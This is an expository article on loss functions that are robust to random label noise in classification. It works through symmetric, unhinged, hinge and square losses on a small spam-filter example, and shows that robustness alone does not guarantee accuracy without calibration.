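# Does robustness to label noise guarantee accuracy? Noise-robust losses and performance on clean data

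## What it means for a loss to be robust to label noise

A classifier is a rule that sorts examples into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail. A learning algorithm builds the rule from labeled training examples, and in most real collections some of the labels are wrong. The algorithm chooses, from a family of candidate rules, the one with the lowest average value of a loss function, a formula that turns a prediction and its label into a penalty. Researchers call a loss function robust to label noise, or noise-tolerant, if the chosen classifier is equally good whether or not the training labels contain random errors. This definition only compares the classifier trained with the errors to the one trained without them, so a loss can be robust even when both classifiers are poor.

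### Scores, margins and errors

Suppose a mail filter's only input for each message is a number x, the count of suspicious words minus the count of names from the recipient's address book. Suppose also that the whole population is twenty equally likely messages, so every average below is exact.

| x | Spam | Legitimate | Class probability η(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 4 | 0.2 |
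| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

The label y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and the class probability η(x) is the probability that a message with that x really is spam. Most classifiers compute a score s(x), a real number whose sign is the prediction. The margin z = y·s(x) is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. With the simplest score, s(x) = x, ten messages have margin 2, seven have margin 1, and the three misclassified messages have margin −1. The zero-one error, the share of examples misclassified, is therefore 3/20 or 15%, and the accuracy is 85%.

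No rule that uses only x can do better. The best prediction at each x is the more probable label, and the rule that always predicts it is the Bayes classifier. Here it predicts spam for x = 1 and x = 2, just as s(x) = x does.

### Losses that stand in for the error

The usual reason for not training by minimising zero-one error directly is that the optimisation problem is neither convex nor smooth, and is computationally hard in general (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2014, *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*). In the example of the twenty emails, scores of the form s(x) = wx have an error of 15% at every positive w and 85% at every negative w, so an algorithm that improves w by small changes has no slope to follow. With many features, finding a linear rule that agrees with 51% of the labels is NP-hard even if some linear rule agrees with 99% of them, which all but rules out an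 efficient general method.

Training therefore minimises a surrogate loss, which is easier to minimise than the zero-one error. Most surrogates are convex, so a downhill search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. However, minimising a surrogate may not minimise the zero-one error. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) shows how a low surrogate loss limits that error. The table gives four common surrogates, their values at the three margins that occur among the emails, and the resulting average for s(x) = x.

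| Loss | Formula | z = −1 | z = 1 | z = 2 | Average over the 20 emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 1 if z < 0, ½ if z = 0, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−z)) | 1.31 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Square | (1 − z)² | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1.10 |
| Unhinged | 1 − z | 2 | 0 | −1 | −0.20 |

Support vector machines use the hinge loss, and logistic regression uses the logistic loss. The square loss is as high at margin 2 as at margin 0, although a margin of 2 is a confident correct answer. The unhinged loss is the hinge loss without its cut-off at zero. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) proposed it as a remedy for noisy labels in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*. The unhinged loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the ten easy emails, at −1 each, outweigh the three mistakes, at 2 each.

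The risk is the average of a loss over a distribution. Training looks for the lowest risk within a model class, the set of score functions the learner may choose from. One possible class for the emails contains the linear scores s(x) = wx with w between −1 and 1. The limits on w are needed because the unhinged risk of such a score is 1 − 1.2w, which has no lowest value if w can grow without bound. As Long and Servedio (2021) point out in *The perils of being unhinged*, the logistic loss has a similar defect on data that a linear rule can separate perfectly, because scaling up the rule's weights raises every margin and so lowers every loss.

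A much cruder class contains only constant scores, s(x) = b with b between −1 and 1. Nine of the twenty messages are spam, so the best constant rule lets every message through and has an error of 45%.

### Flipping labels at random

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) introduced the standard model of label noise. It gives the example of a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by sight during a period when every traveller is thoroughly searched. Sometimes a search misses a smuggler's contraband, or finds someone else's contraband on an innocent traveller. In the model, each label flips independently with the same probability ρ, and the examples themselves are unchanged. This is called symmetric label noise, or random classification noise. The rate ρ must be below 1/2, because at 1/2 the labels carry no information, and above 1/2 each label is more likely to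 be wrong than right.

The model is a strong simplification. Angluin and Laird thought it suited settings where a reliable mechanism selects the examples and a separate, fallible one classifies them. But people who label email probably make more mistakes on ambiguous messages than on obvious ones, which violates the model's assumption of a single error rate.

Under symmetric noise, the probability of seeing the label +1 changes from η(x) to (1 − 2ρ)·η(x) + ρ. With ρ = 0.2, the four class probabilities of the emails move from 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1 to 0.2, 0.32, 0.56 and 0.8. All four move towards 1/2 without crossing it, so the more probable label at each x stays the same, and so does the Bayes classifier.

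Error rates behave just as regularly. A rule disagrees with a noisy label either because the rule is wrong and the label survived, or because the rule is right and the label flipped. For the score s(x) = x that gives 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29. In general, as Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, derive,

noisy error = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × clean error.

Since 1 − 2ρ is positive, the rule with the lowest noisy error also has the lowest clean error. The zero-one error is therefore robust to this kind of noise, but minimising it is computationally hard. The open question was whether any convenient surrogate is also robust.

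### The definition

Manwani and Sastry call the minimisation of a loss noise-tolerant if the classifier that it yields on noisy data has the same probability of error, on clean data, as the one that it yields on clean data. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson made the role of the model class explicit. In their version a loss ℓ and a model class F are together noise-robust if, for every distribution of examples and every ρ from 0 up to but not including 1/2,

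clean error of the minimiser of the clean risk over F = clean error of the minimiser of the noisy risk over F.

Both sides measure the error against true labels, and the noise affects only the training on the right-hand side. If several scores tie for the lowest risk, each side is a set of error rates, and the two sets must be equal. The learner does not need to know ρ.

The two minimisers may differ. With the square loss and the linear scores for the emails, the clean risk is lowest at w = 0.48, and the noisy risk with ρ = 0.2 is lowest at w = 0.288. The noise multiplies every score by 1 − 2ρ = 0.6 but doesn't change any signs, so both classifiers have an error of 15%. The unhinged loss gives w = 1 in both cases, also with an error of 15%.

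The hinge and logistic losses would also meet the definition on these emails. With one feature and no constant term, only the sign of w matters, and noise of this kind cannot reverse it. But the definition requires equality for every distribution, and equality can fail with just two features. In *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (2010), Long and Servedio studied convex potentials: smooth, convex, non-increasing losses that have a negative slope at zero and tend to zero for large margins, such as the logistic and exponential losses. They proved that for each such loss and each noise rate between 0 and 1/2, there is a small separable data set, specific to that loss and rate, on which the linear classifier that minimises the noisy risk has an error of 50%.

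Robustness is a property of a loss and a model class together, because the same loss can be robust with one class and not with another. The logistic loss, for example, is not robust with linear scores. It is robust if the learner may choose any function, because its minimiser then predicts the more probable label at every x, and the noise does not change which label that is. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove the same for every loss that leads to the Bayes classifier when the model class is unrestricted. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute the 2010 failure to the linear model class and not to the losses. That seems a little one-sided, since the square and unhinged losses are robust with linear scores, so the failure depends on the loss as well as the class.

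There is also a technical problem with the claim that convex potentials fail the definition. On separable clean data the logistic risk has no minimiser, so strictly speaking there is nothing to compare the noisy minimiser with. Long and Servedio raise this point about the 2015 paper's reading of their theorem. Bounding the weights avoids the problem for the unhinged loss, which is why later statements usually include a bound.

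Researchers have since applied the definition well beyond spam filters. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) applies the same idea to reward models, which learn from people's choices between two options. In that setting, a flipped label is a preference recorded the wrong way round.

### Equal errors can both be high

The equation does not limit the size of the two errors. It holds whether both are 0% or both are 50%. Long and Servedio informally paraphrase the condition as "you don't do any worse" with noise than without it. A learner that does badly on clean data can easily meet that standard.

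If the spam filter gives every email the same score, s(x) = b, its unhinged risk on clean labels is 1 + 0.1b, which is lowest at b = −1. With ρ = 0.2, the risk becomes 1 + 0.06b, which is also lowest at b = −1. In both cases, the filter lets all mail through and has an error of 45% because it misses all the spam. The error is the same after clean and noisy training, as robustness requires.

A more extreme case is the loss that is zero for every score and label. Every function in the model class then has zero risk, with or without noise, so every function is a minimiser. Among the linear scores for the emails, the minimisers include the Bayes classifier, with 15% error, its opposite, with 85%, and a score of zero, which amounts to a coin toss. The set of possible errors is the same on both sides of the equation, so the zero loss is robust with any model class. Van Rooyen and colleagues use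 this example, and call the loss useless, to explain why robustness is not enough by itself.

The definition requires the two errors to be equal, but whether they are also low depends on several conditions that it does not specify.

The right label must have the lower average loss. At x = 1 spam has a probability of 0.6, so the average unhinged loss is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for a score of +1, against 1.2 for a score of −1, and the better prediction has the lower loss. The zero loss averages 0 for both scores, so it does not distinguish them. A loss that passes this test at every possible class probability is called classification-calibrated. Calibration is a different property from robustness, and Ghosh and colleagues note that the theorems on calibration do not address noise. The logistic loss, for example, is calibrated but not robust with linear scores, while the zero loss is robust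 without being calibrated.

The model class must also allow the right classifier to be chosen. The constant scores fail here because none of them uses x. The condition can also fail when the class contains a perfect classifier but another member has a lower average loss. Risk is an average over all examples, and with a restricted class, a change that improves the score on some examples may worsen it on others. So even if minimising the loss at each x separately would give the right label, minimising the risk over the class can give a classifier that gets some examples wrong. This happens with the unhinged loss on data sets of only three points.

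Finally, training has to reach the minimiser. The definition concerns exact minimisers of the true risk, but a real learner has a finite sample and an optimiser that may stop before reaching the minimum. Noise makes the sample less informative even when it doesn't change the minimiser. On clean labels, the Bayes classifier for the emails beats the best constant rule by 30 percentage points. On noisy labels, the gap shrinks to 18 points at ρ = 0.2 and 3 points at ρ = 0.45, so the learner needs far more examples to tell the two apart. Angluin and Laird therefore allow the running time to grow as the noise rate approaches 1/2.

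The optimiser can also fall short on clean data. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, describe this problem with the mean absolute error, which for a classifier is one minus the probability the network assigns to the labelled class. This loss satisfies the symmetry condition, an algebraic requirement that guarantees robustness to symmetric noise. Yet networks trained on clean labels often do better with cross-entropy, the many-class version of the logistic loss, which has no such guarantee. The gradient of the mean absolute error can become very small during training, and the network then learns slowly or underfits even the correctly labelled examples.

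## How symmetric losses cancel label noise

Some losses are robust to symmetric noise with every model class because a score's losses under the two labels always add up to the same constant C. In terms of the margin z, ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = C for every z. A loss with this property is called symmetric. Flipping a label changes the margin from z to −z, so the loss changes from ℓ(z) to C − ℓ(z).

### The derivation

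Take any score function s and write R for its clean risk, the average of ℓ(z) over correctly labelled examples. Each label survives the noise with probability 1 − ρ and flips with probability ρ, so

noisy risk = (1 − ρ) × average of ℓ(z) + ρ × average of ℓ(−z).

The first average is R. Since ℓ(−z) = C − ℓ(z), the second is C − R. Therefore

noisy risk = (1 − ρ)R + ρ(C − R) = (1 − 2ρ)R + ρC.

Neither 1 − 2ρ nor ρC depends on s. The multiplier 1 − 2ρ is positive when ρ is below 1/2, so the clean and noisy risks rank all score functions in the same order. The two risks therefore have the same minimisers in every model class.

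For the unhinged loss, 1 − z, the constant C is 2. On the twenty emails, the score s(x) = x has a clean risk of −0.20, and with ρ = 0.2 the formula gives a noisy risk of 0.6 × (−0.20) + 0.2 × 2 = 0.28. A direct calculation gives the same result, because the noise lowers the average margin from 1.2 to 0.72, and 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. For the constant score −1, which lets all mail through, the noise raises the risk from 0.90 to 0.94. The gap between the two scores' risks shrinks from 1.10 to 0.66, but s(x) = x still has the lower risk.

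The zero-one error has C = 1, which gives the formula that Manwani and Sastry proved for it. Ghosh and colleagues extended the proof to every loss with a constant sum. They also checked several continuous approximations to the zero-one error, including the sigmoid loss (a smooth S-shaped step) and the ramp loss (a straight slope between two flat stretches). The table lists ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) for eight losses.

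| Loss | z = 0 | z = ±1 | z = ±2 | Convex? | Never negative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 1 | 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^z) | 1 | 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| Ramp, (1 − z)/2 kept between 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| Unhinged | 2 | 2 | 2 | yes | no |
| Hinge | 2 | 2 | 3 | yes | yes |
| Logistic | 1.39 | 1.63 | 2.25 | yes | yes |
| Exponential, e^(−z) | 2 | 3.09 | 7.52 | yes | yes |
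| Square | 2 | 4 | 10 | yes | yes |

The derivation uses the constant sum to show that noise preserves how ℓ ranks models, but it does not show that ℓ ranks accurate models higher. For example, the loss 1 + z is exactly as robust as the unhinged loss, because its two values also sum to 2, but it is lowest when the classifier is confidently wrong. Among the scores wx for the emails, with w between −1 and 1, with or without noise, minimizing this loss gives w = −1, which has an error of 85%. Showing that a symmetric loss ranks good classifiers above bad ones requires a separate proof of calibration.

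### What noise does to other losses

For a loss without a constant sum, the same calculation gives

noisy risk = (1 − 2ρ)R + ρ × average of [ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z)].

The extra average depends on the size of the scores but not on the labels. For the hinge, logistic, exponential and square losses, it grows with that size, so noise penalizes large scores, even correct ones.

Manwani and Sastry give an example with three equally likely points. The points x = 5 and x = 10 have the label −1, x = 11 has the label +1, and the learner fits a score wx + b with the hinge loss. The score 2x − 21 takes the values −11, −1 and 1, so it classifies every point correctly and has a clean risk of 0. The score (x − 8)/3 takes the values −1, 0.67 and 1, so it misclassifies x = 10 and has a clean risk of 0.56. With 30% label noise, the order reverses. The first score has a risk of 1.60 and the second has a risk of 0.82,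 which is the minimum. The cause is the easy point at x = 5, where a score of −11 has a loss of 0 if the label is right but 12 if it is flipped. Every line with zero clean hinge loss has this problem, because it must rise by at least 2 between x = 10 and x = 11, which puts its score at x = 5 at −11 or lower.

The unhinged loss is immune to noise on these points but still performs badly on them. If the length of the vector (w, b) is limited, the minimiser gives all three points negative scores and so misclassifies x = 11. Its error is 1/3 on both clean and noisy labels. The hinge loss also has an error of 1/3 with 30% noise, but its error is zero without noise.

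### Strong robustness

Ordinary robustness concerns only the minimisers of the two risks. Symmetric losses satisfy a stricter condition, which van Rooyen and colleagues call strong robustness. The risk of a score function depends only on how often each combination of label and score occurs. For s(x) = x, for instance, a quarter of the emails have label +1 and score 2. A loss is strongly robust if noise at any rate ρ below 1/2 never changes which of any two distributions of labels and scores has the lower risk. The hinge loss fails this condition on the three points above.

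The formula for the noisy risk shows that symmetry is sufficient. To show that it is also necessary, van Rooyen and colleagues use a corrected loss that Natarajan and colleagues had introduced in 2013. Writing ℓ(y, v) for the loss of score v under label y, the corrected loss is

ℓ′(y, v) = [(1 − ρ)ℓ(y, v) − ρℓ(−y, v)] / (1 − 2ρ).

Its average over noisy labels equals the average of ℓ over clean labels. A strongly robust ℓ must therefore order all distributions exactly as ℓ′ does. By a classical theorem of decision theory, two functions whose averages order all distributions alike can differ only in scale and shift, so ℓ = αℓ′ + β for some numbers α and β. Now add the equations for the two labels. The sum S(v) = ℓ(1, v) + ℓ(−1, v) is the same for ℓ′ as for ℓ, which leaves

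(1 − α)S(v) = 2β.

The right-hand side does not depend on v, so S(v) cannot depend on it either, and the loss is symmetric.

The last step fails if α = 1, a case that the published proof omits. Then β = 0 and ℓ = ℓ′, which is possible only if the loss is the same for both labels. An example is ℓ(z) = z². Label noise cannot change its risk, so it is strongly robust, even though its values for the two labels sum to 2z² rather than a constant. The exception has no practical importance because training with such a loss learns nothing from the labels. For every loss that depends on the label, strong robustness and symmetry are equivalent.

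### Why only one convex loss is symmetric

Symmetry can be written as ℓ(−z) = C − ℓ(z). Suppose that ℓ is convex, so its graph never rises above the line segment between any two of its points. Then ℓ(−z) is also convex, because it is the mirror image of ℓ. But C − ℓ(z) is concave, because it is ℓ turned upside down and shifted. Only a straight line is both convex and concave, so ℓ(z) = a − bz. When b is positive, this is the unhinged loss, up to scale and shift. Van Rooyen and colleagues conclude that it is the only convex loss with strong robustness, which is right if we exclude the reversed loss 1 + z and losses that ignore the label.

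A convex symmetric loss must be a straight line, and any line with nonzero slope eventually drops below zero. A symmetric loss that is never negative and not constant therefore cannot be convex. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2021) credits this result to du Plessis and colleagues (2014).

The unhinged loss is convex but needs a limit on the size of the scores. The sigmoid and ramp losses need no such limit, but a downhill search on them can stop in a poor local minimum. Ghosh and colleagues ran theirs from three starting points and kept the best result. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) offers a compromise, the barrier hinge loss, which is convex, never negative, and symmetric only for margins between −r and r. Outside that interval the loss rises steeply on both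 sides, even for correct predictions, which pushes the learner towards scores for which the symmetry holds.

### The square loss is robust without symmetry

Symmetry is not necessary for ordinary robustness. For the square loss, the sum is 2 + 2z², which is not constant, but Manwani and Sastry proved that this loss is robust with linear scores.

The proof uses the explicit solution for the best weights, w = A⁻¹m, where A is the average of xxᵀ, m is the average of yx, and the vector x includes a constant feature to allow for an intercept. Label noise doesn't change the features, so A stays the same. Flipping a label reverses the sign of yx, so flipping labels with probability ρ changes m to (1 − ρ)m − ρm = (1 − 2ρ)m. The noisy solution is therefore (1 − 2ρ)w, so every score shrinks by the same factor and keeps its sign.

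On the three points where the hinge loss fails, the best square-loss scores are −1.16, −0.03 and 0.19. All three have the correct sign, though the second is close to zero. Label noise at 30% multiplies the scores by 0.4, which leaves their signs unchanged.

The result does not hold for every family of classifiers, although Manwani and Sastry suspected that it does. The argument works only if the model class contains every scaled-down copy of its members, as the class of all linear scores does. Suppose the spam filter can use only s(x) = 0.5x, with an error of 15%, or the constant score −0.1, with an error of 45%. On clean labels their square risks are 0.43 and 0.99, so minimizing the risk selects the better classifier. At ρ = 0.3 the risks are 1.15 and 1.00, so it selects the worse one. With a symmetric loss, the noise could not change which classifier is selected.

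The square loss's robustness doesn't guarantee accuracy either. When Manwani and Sastry tested it on clean data about iris flowers, the classifier trained with the square loss got 92.7% of examples right, compared with 98.7% for the one trained with the logistic loss, which isn't robust.

### More than two classes

With K classes, symmetric noise replaces the true label with probability ρ and picks each of the K − 1 wrong labels equally often. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss symmetric if its values for the K possible labels always sum to a constant C. If the true label has an average loss of R, the wrong labels together have an average loss of C − R, and each receives a share ρ/(K − 1) of the examples. Hence

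noisy risk = (1 − ρ)R + ρ(C − R)/(K − 1) = (1 − ρK/(K − 1))R + ρC/(K − 1).

The multiplier of R is positive when ρ is below 1 − 1/K, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. The limit is higher for ten classes because the wrong labels are spread across nine wrong classes. If 60% of the labels are wrong, the true class still receives 40% of the labels, while each wrong class receives less than 7%.

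The mean absolute error satisfies the condition. If a network assigns the probabilities u₁, …, u_K to the classes, the loss under label k is 1 − u_k. The probabilities add up to 1, so the K losses add up to K − 1. (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry define the loss as twice this, so their constant is 2K − 2.) With three classes and probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the losses are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, which sum to 2. With equal probabilities, the losses are 2/3 each, which also sum to 2. Cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of u_k, sums to 4.27 in the first case and 3.30 in the second. Its sum has no upper limit, because the loss under a label grows without limit as that label's probability approaches zero.

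Ghosh and colleagues compared the two losses by training on noisy labels and testing on clean ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 60% noise reduced accuracy from 99.4% to 58.9% with cross-entropy, but only from 99.2% to 98.0% with the mean absolute error. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy with the mean absolute error fell from 78.1% to 53.3%, although 60% noise is well below the theoretical limit of 90%. They suggest that either the lowest possible risk on CIFAR-10 is high or there are too few examples. Only the second explanation fits the theorem, which holds for symmetric noise however high the lowest risk is. Imperfect optimisation is another possible cause.

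### Unequal noise

Suppose that the people who label the emails miss 40% of the spam but never mark legitimate mail as spam. At x = 1 the true probability of spam is 0.6, but only 36% of the labels there are now "spam". Since most of the labels are "legitimate", the rule with the lowest error on the noisy labels lets these messages through. Its error on clean labels is 20%, compared with 15% for the Bayes classifier. So even the zero-one error is not robust to noise that differs between the classes.

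If the learner knows the two noise rates, reweighting solves the problem. For a symmetric loss, Ghosh and colleagues multiply the loss on examples labelled −1 by

(1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/(1 − ρ₋ + ρ₊),

where ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the flip rates of the true positives and negatives. Here the factor is 0.6/1.4 = 0.43. At x = 1 it reduces the weight of the "legitimate" labels from 0.64 to 0.27, below the 0.36 for "spam", so the right prediction wins again. The weighted noisy risk has the same minimisers as the unweighted clean risk.

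When the noise rates are unknown, the guarantees need stronger assumptions. The 2017 theorem for class-dependent noise requires a symmetric loss with values between 0 and C/(K − 1), which the mean absolute error satisfies. For each class, the true label must remain more common than any particular wrong label. The lowest risk on clean data must also be zero, a condition that Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry call restrictive. For the mean absolute error, this means that some model in the hypothesis class assigns a probability of 1 to the correct label of every example. Because the theorem assumes perfect accuracy on clean data, it cannot be evidence for it.

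Noise can also vary from example to example. With a flip rate of ρ(x), a two-class symmetric loss has

noisy risk = average of (1 − 2ρ(x))ℓ(z) + C × average of ρ(x).

The noise no longer shrinks all losses equally. It gives less weight to examples whose labels are less reliable, which can change the minimiser. Manwani and Sastry placed 36 points evenly around a circle, labelled the upper half +1 and the lower half −1, and flipped labels at a rate of 40% on only twelve of the points. With linear scores, the square loss classifies every point correctly when trained on the clean labels but misclassifies four when trained on the noisy ones. The unhinged loss is symmetric, but it makes the same four mistakes because it gives the same dividing line when points are spread evenly in all directions.

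Ghosh and colleagues proved a partial guarantee for symmetric losses that are never negative. If the lowest clean risk is ε and no flip rate exceeds ρ_max, the model learned from noisy data has a clean risk of at most ε/(1 − 2ρ_max). At a maximum flip rate of 40%, this limit is 5ε. That is useful if ε is tiny, but at ε = 0.2 the limit is 1, which the sigmoid loss never exceeds anyway.

### Balanced error and ranking

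Another option is to target the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates on the two classes, so each class counts equally however common it is. The table compares two filters under the noise that mislabels 40% of the spam.

| Rule | Error, clean labels | Error, noisy labels | Balanced error, clean labels | Balanced error, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block x = 1 and x = 2 | 15% | 29% | 14.6% | 23.4% |
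| Block only x = 2 | 20% | 22% | 22.2% | 29.1% |

The noise reverses the order of the ordinary errors but not of the balanced errors. Charoenphakdee and colleagues explain why in a model that covers both symmetric and class-dependent noise. Let π be the share of true positives among the examples labelled positive, and π′ their share among those labelled negative, with π greater than π′. The balanced risk is the surrogate version of the balanced error, the average of the mean losses on the two classes. For a symmetric loss,

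noisy balanced risk = (π − π′) × clean balanced risk + C(1 − π + π′)/2.

This has the same form as the formula for symmetric noise, with a positive multiplier and a constant, so the minimisers stay the same. The learner doesn't need to know π or π′. For other losses, the constant becomes a term that depends on the scores and can move the minimiser.

The same formula holds for ranking. The usual measure of ranking quality is the AUC, the probability that a random positive example has a higher score than a random negative one. Training applies the loss to the difference between the scores of two examples, one from each labelled set. If both labels are wrong, the difference has the wrong sign, so by symmetry its loss is C minus the correct loss. If the two examples have the same true class, either order is equally likely, and their loss averages C/2 whatever the scores are.

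Charoenphakdee and colleagues credit Menon and colleagues (2015) with proving both results for the zero-one loss, and van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) with extending the balanced-error result to all symmetric losses. Their own 2019 paper extended the AUC result in the same way.

Neither result guarantees a low ordinary error. If one class is more common, the rule with the lowest balanced error may not have the lowest ordinary error. AUC does not depend on the threshold that turns scores into decisions, so a filter could rank every spam message above every legitimate one and still block all mail because its threshold is too low.

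Charoenphakdee and colleagues trained on data in which truly positive examples made up 65% of those labelled positive and 45% of those labelled negative. On twonorm, a standard two-class data set, small networks reached a balanced accuracy (one minus the balanced error) of 96.7% with the unhinged loss and 95.4% with the sigmoid loss, against 80.2% with the logistic loss. The savage loss, which is bounded but not symmetric, reached only 75.9%, so boundedness alone does not explain the advantage. The unhinged loss did much worse when the team trained larger convolutional networks to tell odd from even digits, which they suspect is because it has no lower bound. The theorem applies equally to the unhinged and sigmoid losses, so the difference could not have been predicted from it.

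## When a robust loss aims at the right classifier

Symmetric noise does not change how a symmetric loss ranks classifiers, but the ranking may be wrong even without noise, as it is for the loss 1 + z. The theory of classification calibration identifies the losses that rank the right classifier first when the learner may choose any function. Statisticians developed the theory for clean labels, but it can also be applied to noisy ones to separate the useful symmetric losses from the useless ones. It also weakens the case for symmetric losses, because the logistic loss is robust too when the learner may choose any function.

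### Calibration, one score at a time

If the learner may choose any function, its score at one x places no limit on its score at another, so it can minimise the risk by finding the best score at each x separately. At an x with class probability η(x), a score v has the average loss

conditional risk = η(x)ℓ(v) + (1 − η(x))ℓ(−v).

The first term comes from the examples labelled +1, whose margin is v, and the second from those labelled −1, whose margin is −v. The risk of a score function is the average of its conditional risks.

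Bartlett and colleagues define calibration by comparing the lowest conditional risk that any score can reach with the lowest that a score can reach if it is zero or has the sign of the less probable label. A loss is classification-calibrated if the second risk is strictly higher at every class probability except 1/2, where the labels are equally probable.

Under the exponential loss, the emails with x = 1, of which 60% are spam, have conditional risk 0.6e^(−v) + 0.4e^v at score v. Its minimum is 0.980, at v = ½ ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.20. Among scores that are zero or negative, the best is zero, with a conditional risk of 1, so a wrong prediction has a risk at least 0.020 above the minimum. For a general class probability η, the minimum is 2√(η(1 − η)) and the lowest risk for a wrong prediction is still 1. These differ whenever η isn't 1/2, so the exponential loss is calibrated.

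A convex loss is calibrated if its slope at zero, ℓ′(0), is negative. The slope of the conditional risk at v = 0 is (2η − 1)ℓ′(0). When η is above 1/2, this slope is also negative, so a small positive score has lower risk than a score of zero. Because the conditional risk is convex, every negative score has at least as much risk as zero. The same argument with the signs reversed covers η below 1/2. The hinge, logistic, exponential, square and unhinged losses are all calibrated for this reason.

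### From low risk to low error

Calibration describes exact minimisers, but training usually only gets close to one. In practice, we need to know whether a nearly minimal surrogate risk implies a nearly minimal error. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds* (2025) calls a surrogate risk consistent for a given distribution if any sequence of functions that minimises it also minimises the error. Bayes-consistency requires this for every distribution. The paper treats the question of consistency in ordinary two-class classification as well studied.

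Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, studied how close a classifier can come to the Bayes error by minimising a convex upper bound on the zero-one error. The answer depends on the loss. Zhang proved that certain methods of this kind are consistent, which helped explain why boosting and support vector machines work well. Bartlett and colleagues then simplified the analysis and extended it to all nonnegative losses, convex or not.

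Their main theorem uses two quantities. The excess error is the amount by which a classifier's error exceeds that of the Bayes classifier. The excess risk is the amount by which its surrogate risk exceeds the lowest that any function can reach. For each loss there is a function ψ such that, for every classifier and every distribution,

ψ(excess error) ≤ excess risk.

The function ψ comes from comparing error and conditional risk at an x where the classifier predicts the less probable label. This prediction raises the error by |2η − 1|, because the classifier is wrong with the larger of the two probabilities instead of the smaller. It also raises the conditional risk by at least the difference between the two numbers in the definition of calibration. As a function of θ = |2η − 1|, that difference is ψ(θ) if it is convex; otherwise, ψ is the largest convex function that lies below it. Because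 ψ is convex, the inequality at each x still holds after averaging over all x.

For the exponential loss, ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²). Suppose a filter scores all the emails nearly ideally except those with x = 1, which it scores just below zero. Its excess risk is a quarter of 0.020, or 0.005, and its excess error is a quarter of 0.2, or 5 percentage points. From the excess risk alone, the theorem guarantees an excess error of at most 10 points. Guaranteeing 1 point would require an excess risk of about 0.00005, a hundred times smaller. Bartlett and colleagues prove that no better guarantee of this form is possible, because for every θ some distribution and classifier come arbitrarily close to equality.

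If the loss is calibrated, ψ is positive everywhere except at zero, so the excess error goes to zero whenever the excess risk does. No useful bound exists for an uncalibrated loss. Calibration and Bayes-consistency are therefore equivalent. However, both are defined relative to the best of all functions, and a learner with a limited model class may never get its excess risk near zero.

### The test for symmetric losses

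Since non-negative symmetric losses aren't convex, the slope at zero does not settle whether they are calibrated. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found an exact test that is almost as simple. For a symmetric loss, ℓ(−v) = C − ℓ(v), so the conditional risk becomes

(1 − η)C + (2η − 1)ℓ(v).

Only the last term depends on the score. The best score minimizes ℓ if η is above 1/2 and maximizes it if η is below 1/2, and by symmetry the second score is the negative of the first. The best score therefore has the right sign exactly when ℓ is lowest at a positive margin.

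A symmetric loss is calibrated if and only if its infimum, the lowest value it reaches or approaches, is strictly lower over positive margins than over zero and negative margins. In the table, D is the difference between these two infima.

| Symmetric loss | Infimum, z > 0 | Infimum, z ≤ 0 | D | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| Ramp | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| Unhinged, scores from −1 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
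| 1 + z, scores from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | no |
| (1 − sin z)/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

Any symmetric loss that never increases and slopes down at zero passes this test, which covers the symmetric losses people use in practice. The two losses that fail are artificial, but they show the two ways a perfectly robust loss can miss the right classifier.

Minimizing the loss 1 + z favors the wrong label. Its conditional risk is 1 + (2η − 1)v, which equals 1 + 0.8v at η = 0.9. With scores between −1 and 1, the risk is 1.8 for the most confident correct prediction and 0.2 for the most confident wrong one. A learner that could choose any function with scores in this range would predict the less probable label at every x, and would do so more reliably with more data.

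The loss (1 − sin z)/2 is indifferent. It is symmetric because sin(−z) = −sin z, which makes the two values add up to 1. At η = 0.9 the conditional risk is

0.1 + 0.8 × (1 − sin v)/2 = 0.5 − 0.4 sin v.

The lowest possible value is 0.1, reached at any score where the sine is 1. One such score is π/2, or 1.57, which predicts the more likely label and is wrong 10% of the time. Another is −3π/2, or −4.71, which predicts the less likely label and is wrong 90% of the time. Both minimise the loss equally well. Label noise at a rate of 0.2 changes the conditional risk to 0.5 − 0.24 sin v, which has the same minimisers, so the loss is fully robust to this noise. On the twenty emails, its minimisers have errors ranging from 15% to 85%, with or without noise.

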